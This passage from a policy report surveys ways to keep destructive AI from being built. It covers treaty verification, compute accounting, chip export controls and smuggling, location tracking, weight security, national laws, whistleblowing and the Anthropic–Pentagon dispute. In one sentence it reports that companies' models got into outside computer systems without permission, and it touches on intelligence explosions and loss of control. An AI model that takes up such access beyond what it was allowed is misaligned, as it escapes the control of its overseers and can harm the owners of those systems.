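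Research on verification supports a high limit better than a low one. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas MIRI's draft would require registration of clusters as small as 17 chips. But inspectors may have to check small data centers too. Harack and colleagues assumed, as a worst case, that developers could train large models across many of them with little loss of efficiency.

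### Public compute accounts

AI companies could start publishing accounts of how they use their compute before any treaty exists. Dean and Larsen, who also helped to write Plan A, propose regular disclosures of this kind in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on 17 November 2026.

Each company would log details of each computing job, such as the user, chip type and model. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, then separate work that makes AI more capable from other work, such as serving customers or screening for misuse. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals with an estimated error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the accounts. In one example, a company that slows down cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of its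 compute and uses 51 percent to serve customers.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could use outside chips that are missing from the accounts, or label capabilities research as something else. They estimate that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

That might be accurate enough to tell whether the industry has slowed down, but not to rule out a secret weapon. If the error is a share of all the compute a company uses, it would be between 36,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents for each of the five leading American developers, based on Epoch AI's figures. The larger number could train a model the size of Grok 4 in two to eight months, depending on how efficiently the chips ran.

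### If the agreement collapsed

Plan A would hold back software while companies kept adding chips. Davidson compares the chips to dry tinder. If the deal failed, companies could quickly use them to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves. The companies could also start using all the algorithms the consortium had forbidden.

Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 might therefore take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and as little as a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). The estimate is uncertain. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of open questions about the plan, estimates that a tenfold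 change in compute changes the speed by a factor of six, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. On that range, an explosion in 2033 could be anywhere from 12 to 64 times faster than in 2030.

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter cheating. Each country would put its data centers where the other could destroy them, and its chips would stop working without regular coded messages from its rival. Davidson doubts that a government could detect a breach and respond within days. Even if it could, it might hold back because it would expect to lose its own data centers in return.

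Davidson would rather freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could always add chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones. Larsen agrees that a version of Plan A could mainly limit compute, and thinks this version would be easier to enforce. But better software is likely to leak to covert projects, including any that want to build destructive AI.

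MIRI's draft has less of this problem, because it restricts new algorithms and lets the council cap chip production. But it leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty might advance quickly with them, whereas rebuilding the whole chip industry from nothing could take a decade or more. They accept this danger so that people can keep using today's AI.

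How much Davidson's objection matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If uncontrolled AI were almost certain to cause extinction, a faster collapse could hardly make things worse. But Davidson thinks the plan could greatly increase the danger if the risk were only about 10 percent and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion.

### Systems too small for the limit

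Rules aimed at superintelligence could miss a much smaller system that someone built to kill. MIRI's draft doesn't require anyone to report training runs below 10²² FLOP, and it encourages applied research such as drug discovery, which would be good cover for designing poisons. A group that fine-tuned an open-weight model to remove its safeguards would probably stay far below the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public.

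The draft is stronger on medium-sized systems. It would begin monitoring at 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the threshold above which the 2023 US executive order required reports on biological models. Inspectors would see the training data, which can be good evidence of a developer's intentions, and the technical body could test finished models for dangerous abilities in particular fields. But the technical body could also relax the rules for medical technology and other work it considers safe, and a hostile project would have a strong reason to apply for that treatment.

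A limit on the largest models would also help indirectly. If the leading companies stopped at a certain level of capability, open-weight models would soon stop there too, and so would the capabilities of small groups that rely on them. The benefit shrinks the longer governments wait, because more capable models will already be public. Under Plan A, the limit would keep rising and people everywhere would have access to the new systems, but only through monitored data centers.

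A verified limit is therefore more useful against a state that wants the most powerful weapon possible than against a small group that could do great harm with a much weaker one. A ban on building AI for harmful purposes would legally apply to the small group, but police would still have to find it.

### Political support

No government has adopted either plan. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not exist, and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. They suggest that governments start with joint declarations and shared information, then give advance notice of large training runs, and only later agree to binding limits. They note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports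 it. Critics have called Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism that violates the spirit of American constitutional rights, according to the newsletter Aventine.

Britain has proposed something much weaker. On 30 November 2026 Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote in 2027 when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies. The compact would commit countries to four principles. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". The UK AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

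The Prime Minister's Office announcement does not mention limits on compute, a register of chips or inspections of one country by another. Independent checks on companies could give experts practice with methods that a stricter treaty would need. But the four principles are mostly about companies, and a government that wanted to build destructive AI in its own laboratories could sign up to them without letting inspectors in.

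## The case for denying dangerous actors the means

Nonproliferation, which means keeping a weapon or the means to make it from spreading to more actors, needs only the suppliers to cooperate, whereas a treaty with inspectors works only if the builder's government signs it. If chipmakers refuse to sell to a hostile buyer and AI companies keep their best models secure, the buyer's intentions matter much less. Suppliers can turn away a customer on suspicion, without proving what a project is for.

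Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that export controls and very strong security around model weights could make a treaty unnecessary, but only in the short term. If these measures preserved the American lead, the US government could govern frontier AI through domestic law without fearing that someone else would build it. They also note that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so a later verified agreement would need fewer governments to take part.

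### A supply chain with few suppliers

Governments can also restrict supply at points other than TSMC's factories and ASML's lithography machines. Nvidia and a handful of other companies design most advanced AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-speed memory they use. Almost all of these companies are in the United States or friendly countries. American rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American software and tools.

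Chipmaking tools are easier to control than the chips. A chip fits in a suitcase, but ASML's most advanced machines are the size of a bus and need regular servicing. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell those machines to China. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei with older equipment, which is slower and produces more defective chips. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

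Even so, this production gives the Chinese government, and anyone it supplies, a source of chips that other countries cannot cut off. Some American officials hoped that selling China older Nvidia chips would keep it dependent on American designs. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that the decision to sell one such chip, the H200, helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but does not appear to change China's drive to make its own chips.

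### Export controls and smuggling

An export control requires a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods to certain buyers or countries. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. As of late 2026, it bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and considers H200 sales case by case. The Commerce Department confirmed in May that a seller also needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

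Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; let Congress block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
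| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; give partner countries 150 days to align their rules |

The House's annual defence bill included all three bills by 8 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed it. The MATCH Act depends on allies who would lose business. ASML, for example, expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

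Smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips past existing controls. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each chip matched an H100, together they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under two months, but the chips are spread among many different buyers.

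The estimate is uncertain because it has to include undetected smuggling. Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes. If those account for half of all smuggling, the true total is twice the known amount, but if they account for a tenth, the total is ten times the known amount.

Some known smuggling cases are large. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. American officials are also examining Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that made deals with Nvidia worth a reported $12 billion. They suspect it diverted some of the chips to China.

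Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed, explains that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Any of them can divert it, usually outside the United States, where American police cannot easily intervene. The Commerce Department's export bureau relies on trade records, tips and overseas checks, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as "extremely constrained". Reuters reported in 2025 that officials had also hidden tracking devices in suspicious shipments.

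Despite smuggling on this scale, the controls have probably made it harder for Chinese companies to match the five leading American developers. Even 450,000 H100s would be fewer than any of the five used at the end of 2025. Preventing destructive AI is harder, because a hostile project may need only a few thousand chips.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

A project that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them from a cloud provider. Providers can check who a customer is, who owns the company and who will use the computers, much as banks check for money laundering. Providers can also cut off a customer, which a chip seller cannot do after delivery.

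Until recently, American export rules mostly covered physical shipments, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent restricted chips in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. Overseas data centers that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that data centers must check for direct and indirect ownership by people in the restricted countries.

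The rule took effect within days because the department skipped the usual public consultation. A later administration could withdraw the rule. The House has passed a bill that would write controls on remote access into law, and the AI Overwatch Act contains similar language.

Customers could still pass these checks by using front companies, and providers that use Chinese chips have little reason to follow American rules. The rule also focuses on links to particular countries, so a terrorist group that rented a modest number of chips through a European company might raise no suspicion.

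### Chips that report their location

If officials could verify where exported chips were, they would know which shipments to investigate. The most promising method measures how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back. A trusted server sends a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in five milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but would need a stolen copy of its key to make it seem closer.

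CSET compared signal timing with GPS, inventory software and inspections in person, by post and by video. Tavenner reports that only signal timing and physical inspections met CSET's four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing.

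Signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to CSET figures in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That can show which country the chip is in, but usually not which building, and it can't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster run by a middleman with ties to China. Location checks therefore need to be combined with customer checks.

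No law yet requires location checks. On 30 November Nvidia said, without giving a start date, that it would make newer cloud companies outside the United States use its tracking software, which measures signal delays and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's staff privately told a sponsor of the bill that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026).

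The bill may be weaker than its name suggests. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, quotes a committee draft that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose "periodic" audits instead of signal timing. Rehman objects that smugglers could move chips before an expected audit. Neither method would locate chips that smugglers have already taken offline.

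### Security of model weights

A thief who copies a finished model's weights avoids most of the cost of developing it. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Companies can protect weights by limiting which employees can access them, encrypting them and restricting how fast data can leave the building. At one megabyte a second, copying 700 gigabytes would take about eight days, so security staff would have more time to notice the theft.

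In 2024 the research institute RAND described five levels of security for model weights. The lowest would stop amateurs, and the highest would withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND judged that no company could yet reach the highest level and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Securing weights is therefore a more realistic defence against criminals and terrorists than against a major intelligence service.

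Governments mostly leave it to companies to keep powerful models from dangerous actors. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. The European Union's AI Act does require adequate cybersecurity for models that pose systemic risks.

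A rival can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights, by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of doing this. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but better security around the weights does not prevent this kind of copying.

### Limits on releasing dangerous models

Protecting a model's weights from theft is pointless if the developer publishes them. For most technology, open release spreads benefits and lets outsiders find faults, but publishing a model that could seriously help with mass killing is also a form of proliferation. A developer could test each model before release and offer a dangerous one only through an online service, where staff can monitor requests and block users.

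Meta tried to limit access to its first Llama model in February 2023 by sending the weights only to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, someone had posted them online. Sharing weights with many trusted people is therefore little safer than publishing them.

American export law generally doesn't cover published information, and the Biden administration's rule on model weights exempted open models. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open release. The three bills before Congress concern chips and chipmaking tools. European law requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the dangers, even when the weights are open, but does not ban publication outright.

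Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. If leading companies offered a dangerous ability only through an online service, but developers elsewhere kept publishing model weights, anyone might be able to download a similar model about four months later. The estimate comes from general tests of ability, so the delay for any particular danger could be longer or shorter. Extending the delay would require the cooperation of every developer near the frontier, including Chinese companies that American law does not reach.

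### Controls on hazardous biological data

AI systems learn biology from data, so developers can leave the most dangerous data out of training. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data of Evo 2, an open model that analyses and generates genetic sequences. Other researchers later restored much of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on sequences from viruses that infect people.

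In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute got better results with small language models by filtering out text related to biological weapons before training. The models remained resistant to learning the subject through further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, or very roughly 200 million words. But they could use dangerous information when someone included it in a question.

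These results suggest that filtering works best when the missing data are also hard to get elsewhere. Scientists could keep new data of this kind, such as measurements of which mutations make a virus spread more easily, in databases open only to vetted users. Such controls are largely voluntary. The limits the United States introduced in 2025 on sending bulk genetic data to China cover human data but not pathogen data. Restrictions would also come too late for the many sequences already in public databases, and a state with its own high-security laboratories could produce new data itself.

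### What earlier supplier groups achieved

For decades, governments have tried to deny each other the ingredients of weapons. Three groups of supplier countries agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each member enforces the controls under its own law.

| Group | What members control | What they probably delayed | What they failed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (48 governments, first met in 1975) | Nuclear material and equipment, and related dual-use goods | Plutonium programmes in South Korea and Pakistan, which lost planned purchases of French reprocessing plants under American pressure | Pakistan's uranium bomb; A. Q. Khan's sales of centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea |
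| Australia Group (42 countries and the EU, founded in 1985) | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Iraq's production of nerve agents, as Iraq turned to making its own ingredients | Syria's stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes; the sarin that the cult Aum Shinrikyo released in Tokyo |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (42 countries, founded in 1996) | Conventional arms and dual-use technology, including some electronics | Hard to show, because members decide on their own exports | The flow of Western electronics into Russian missiles |

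Nobody can say exactly how long the groups delayed weapons programmes, because those programmes also faced other pressures. Pakistan lost access to a French plant, but then built centrifuges with designs Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts bought from European companies. Many of those parts were not on any control list at the time. The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a list of dual-use goods only in 1992, after inspectors had found how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its bomb programme.

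Aum Shinrikyo is the most worrying precedent for a group that might build destructive AI. The cult bought its chemicals inside Japan through front companies, so no exporter could refuse the sale. Most chip controls have the same gap because they restrict sales by destination country, and would not stop a violent group in a country where sales are permitted.

The Wassenaar Arrangement would be the natural place to agree on export controls for AI chips, but it decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block them. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan acted outside it when they restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China. A small coalition can act faster, but China can more easily portray its controls as commercial rivalry rather than an effort to prevent mass killing.

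### Why a model is not like enriched uranium

Nuclear inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for one weapon, and a state that wants a second bomb has to enrich more. Training an AI model, like enriching uranium, takes scarce equipment, a lot of power and months of work. But copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so if one is stolen, chip controls can limit only how many copies the thief runs at once.

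The compute needed for a given AI ability also shrinks as science advances, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink much. If the chips that went to Russia through India matched H100s, 8,000 of them would need about eight years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. At the rate of improvement that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, they could reach the same ability in about 11 months if they started two years later. A shipment that looks harmless under today's threshold could therefore become dangerous even if no chips were added. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues on similar grounds that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, and favours several layers of control.

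AI chips also have far more lawful uses than highly enriched uranium. Only about a dozen countries enrich uranium, and few private companies have any reason to hold the highly enriched form, so an unexplained purchase stands out. Hospitals, banks and universities all buy AI chips, and a supplier that refused every buyer who might misuse them would lose nearly all its customers.

Denial therefore works best against a hostile government or group that is far behind and has no supplier of its own. It delays China less, and it does almost nothing to restrain the suppliers themselves. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to American companies, which need no export licence to use it at home.

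## The case for oversight within each country

A country's police and regulators can act against a company based there even if it needs no export licence. The government of the country where a project is based can usually detect it sooner than anyone abroad, and has more ways to stop it. Officials can search a building with a warrant, question staff under oath, freeze bank accounts and read tax and electricity records, all without another state's consent.

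A court can also order a company to hand over the internal records that show what a project is for. Domestic authorities therefore have a realistic chance of stopping it during recruitment or the first experiments, when there is nothing for foreign satellites to photograph.

All of this assumes that the host government is willing and able to stop the project. Most governments would want to stop a terrorist cell or a group of rogue employees. The assumption fails when the state is too weak to act or is building the AI itself.

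### Which rules a hostile builder would ignore

| Tool | How it works | What a builder with harmful intent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Developers need permission before a large training run or a release | Not apply, or apply with a false purpose |
| Review boards | Experts approve or reject research before it starts | Avoid the board, or show it a harmless project |
| Mandatory disclosure | Developers publish or file safety plans and test results | File nothing, or lie |
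| Incident reports | Developers tell a regulator when something goes wrong | Stay silent |
| Resident inspectors | Officials work at the site every day | Move the work to a site without inspectors |
| Criminal penalties | Prosecutors can charge anyone who takes part | Accept the risk, though staff and suppliers may not |
| Whistleblower protection | The law shields staff who report wrongdoing | Recruit loyal people and tell them little |

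The first four tools depend on the builder coming forward, so someone planning mass murder would ignore them or lie. They can still help indirectly, because if every honest developer registers its large training runs, an unregistered run stands out. Failing to register can also be an offence itself, so prosecutors need not prove intent. A cloud company could also ask to see a customer's licence before renting out thousands of chips.

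Resident inspectors are harder to avoid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at every US nuclear power plant. Inspectors at an AI company could look at training data, get to know the staff and notice when a team moved behind a locked door. But the US has only a few dozen nuclear plants and far more data centers, and inspectors can only work at sites the government knows about.

Criminal penalties won't deter a suicidal attacker. In the United States, developing a biological weapon can already bring life imprisonment. The threat of prison matters more to the engineers, accountants and suppliers whom a project needs, and it gives them a reason to talk to the police first. Whistleblower protection also encourages these people to report the project, and a builder cannot opt out of the law that provides it.

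### The law in December 2026

No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a general licence to train a powerful AI model. The main laws and proposals rely mostly on disclosure.

| Measure | Who it covers | What they must disclose | Who can order a halt | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice of models above the threshold; technical documents; serious incidents | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Mostly exempt, unless they are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights |
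| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework; a report on each new model; critical incidents | Nobody | Large developers send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely as in California | Largely as in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Nobody | Largely as in California |
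| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Staff and contractors of AI companies | Nothing; it would protect people who choose to report | Nobody | It would protect reports about them too |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies | Reports to their own boards | No official | Covers training as well as deployment |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (federal bill) | Anyone developing superintelligence or its listed precursors | Its main rule is a ban | The act itself would pause advanced development | A ban on development would cover them |

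The EU's law is the strongest in force. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Running at 25 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the law's lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, in six to seven weeks.

But the act is mainly a product-safety law. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model, for example by fine-tuning it, normally takes on the developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute, and removing safeguards takes far less.

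SB 53 goes further by covering companies' internal use of models. Large developers must send California's emergency office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a leading AI company and would not deter a terrorist. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a secret federal project would probably fall outside the law's main duties.

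New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

Both state laws are politically vulnerable. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law to override them. The Senate had rejected one version of this idea that July, voting 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but if Congress overrode them without replacing them, the leading American developers would have hardly any binding duty to tell an American authority about their riskiest models.

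In September 2026 the Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president signed with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as four layers of control. A company's developers monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including biological, chemical and cyber risks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

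The accord followed several cases in which companies' models got into outside computer systems without permission, and its controls suit accidents of that kind. It creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The four layers could expose a rogue team inside one of the six companies, but they do nothing about a company that didn't sign or a plan that the board itself supports.

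The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the definitions would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill has not become law. Like other limits on capability, it would miss most small systems.

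### How whistleblowing works

A project can hide its chips from an inspector more easily than it can hide its purpose from everyone who works on it. Defectors have exposed secret weapons programmes. An employee can get a secret project halted only if they understand what it is for, find a safe way to report it, and reach someone with the power to act.

SB 53 requires large developers to let staff report dangers anonymously inside the company and to send them monthly updates on their report. An internal channel helps when managers don't know about the problem, but an employee whose managers are responsible for it needs an outside channel. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel where people can report anonymously and still answer follow-up questions.

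The law can also forbid retaliation. SB 53 protects employees who warn the state attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage safety risks. An engineer who builds the training data, or a contractor who maintains the chips, would have to rely on general employment law, which usually gives clearer protection to people who report a crime than to people who report something dangerous but legal.

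The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors across the AI industry. A worker punished for reporting could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long, go to court. Remedies would include getting the job back and twice the lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to sign these rights away. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

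Protection only returns whistleblowers to where they were before they spoke, but a reward can make up for a ruined career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the sanctions it collects if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. In 2023 the SEC paid one person $279 million.

The SEC's programme covers breaches of securities law, so it would apply to an AI company that lied to investors about safety but not to most secret weapons projects. Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine also suits destructive AI badly, because a terrorist cell won't yield a large fine and a government won't usually fine itself. A fixed payment would suit these cases better. The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme already makes such payments for information about terrorism.

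Rewards attract bad tips as well as good ones. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than half of them. An office receiving reports about destructive AI would need staff who could tell a weapons project from a drug-discovery company reported by an angry former employee. It would also need to work quickly, since the early stages of a project may last only months.

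The leaders of a secret project can reduce the risk of whistleblowing by dividing the work. One team might train a model on chemistry while another builds laboratory equipment, and neither would learn how the leaders meant to combine their work. Fanatical groups also recruit people who share their aims. Whistleblowing is therefore most promising against a project that needs many specialists who don't share its aims.

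### Reports from inside classified work

Someone who exposes a classified project to a newspaper may go to prison, even if the project is illegal. Staff normally have to report concerns through channels run by other people with security clearances, and they often can't show the evidence to their own lawyer.

A 1998 US law lets intelligence staff and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint looks credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019, other officials advised the acting director of national intelligence that a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president did not count as an urgent concern, and he withheld it from Congress until after a public dispute.

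The 1998 law didn't forbid retaliation. Later rules do, but they mostly leave complaints to executive branch officials instead of the courts. An agency can also end someone's career by withdrawing a security clearance, a decision that judges are very reluctant to review.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes better ways for staff to raise concerns about a future US government project to build AI that matches humans at all mental tasks. Technical staff could object through a representative who kept their names secret, and the process would have to resolve the objection instead of just recording it. The law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up made a catastrophe less likely. At present, an employee of a government contractor may have to show evidence of a "substantial and specific danger" to be protected.

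Urgent warnings would travel through a system modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a faster warning won't help if the person who receives it already knows about the project and approves of it.

### When the government is the builder

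Domestic oversight is hardest when the government itself runs the secret project. The police answer to that government, the records are classified, and officials can tell staff that the work is lawful and essential. In democracies, a few institutions might still intervene.

Legislators can cut off a secret project's funding. American law requires the Pentagon to report its most secret programmes to the defence committees in Congress, but the defence secretary can limit some reports to the committees' senior members. A few politicians may then have to judge a technical project without help. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members who knew about a secret surveillance programme, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate it, partly because he could not consult his staff. An AI project would be at least as hard to judge, and officials could hide much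 of its cost in an ordinary computing budget.

Inspectors general have trained staff and can demand documents. But the defense secretary can block the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain intelligence and operational matters, though the secretary must then tell Congress. The president can also replace inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

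Military lawyers offer another check. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the countries that have joined it to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon. The United States has not joined, but its armed forces review new weapons under their own policy. These reviews can stop a badly conceived weapon before an army uses it. However, they rarely become public, and the government that wants the weapon also employs the reviewers.

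Hastings-Woodhouse would add a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major steps such as training a new model. Both junior technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The proposals mainly address accidental loss of control of AI, though they include planning for an attempt by insiders to seize power. A board outside the chain of command could also reject a project aimed at mass harm, but a president who wanted such a project would have reason to hide it from the board.

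All these checks presuppose independent legislators, auditors or courts. In an authoritarian state, the remaining checks may be reluctant officials and foreign pressure.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, and a company may refuse to help. The best recent test of that power came when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Neither use is necessarily destructive AI, but a supplier asked to help with mass killing would face similar pressure.

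American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

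Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Government lawyers later described a narrower ban to the California court, under which contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

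The government's main argument is that a private company should not be able to veto a lawful use of its AI, because voters choose the president, Congress makes the law, and commanders answer to both. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to a restriction. In an emergency, people could die while the Pentagon waits for a company's permission.

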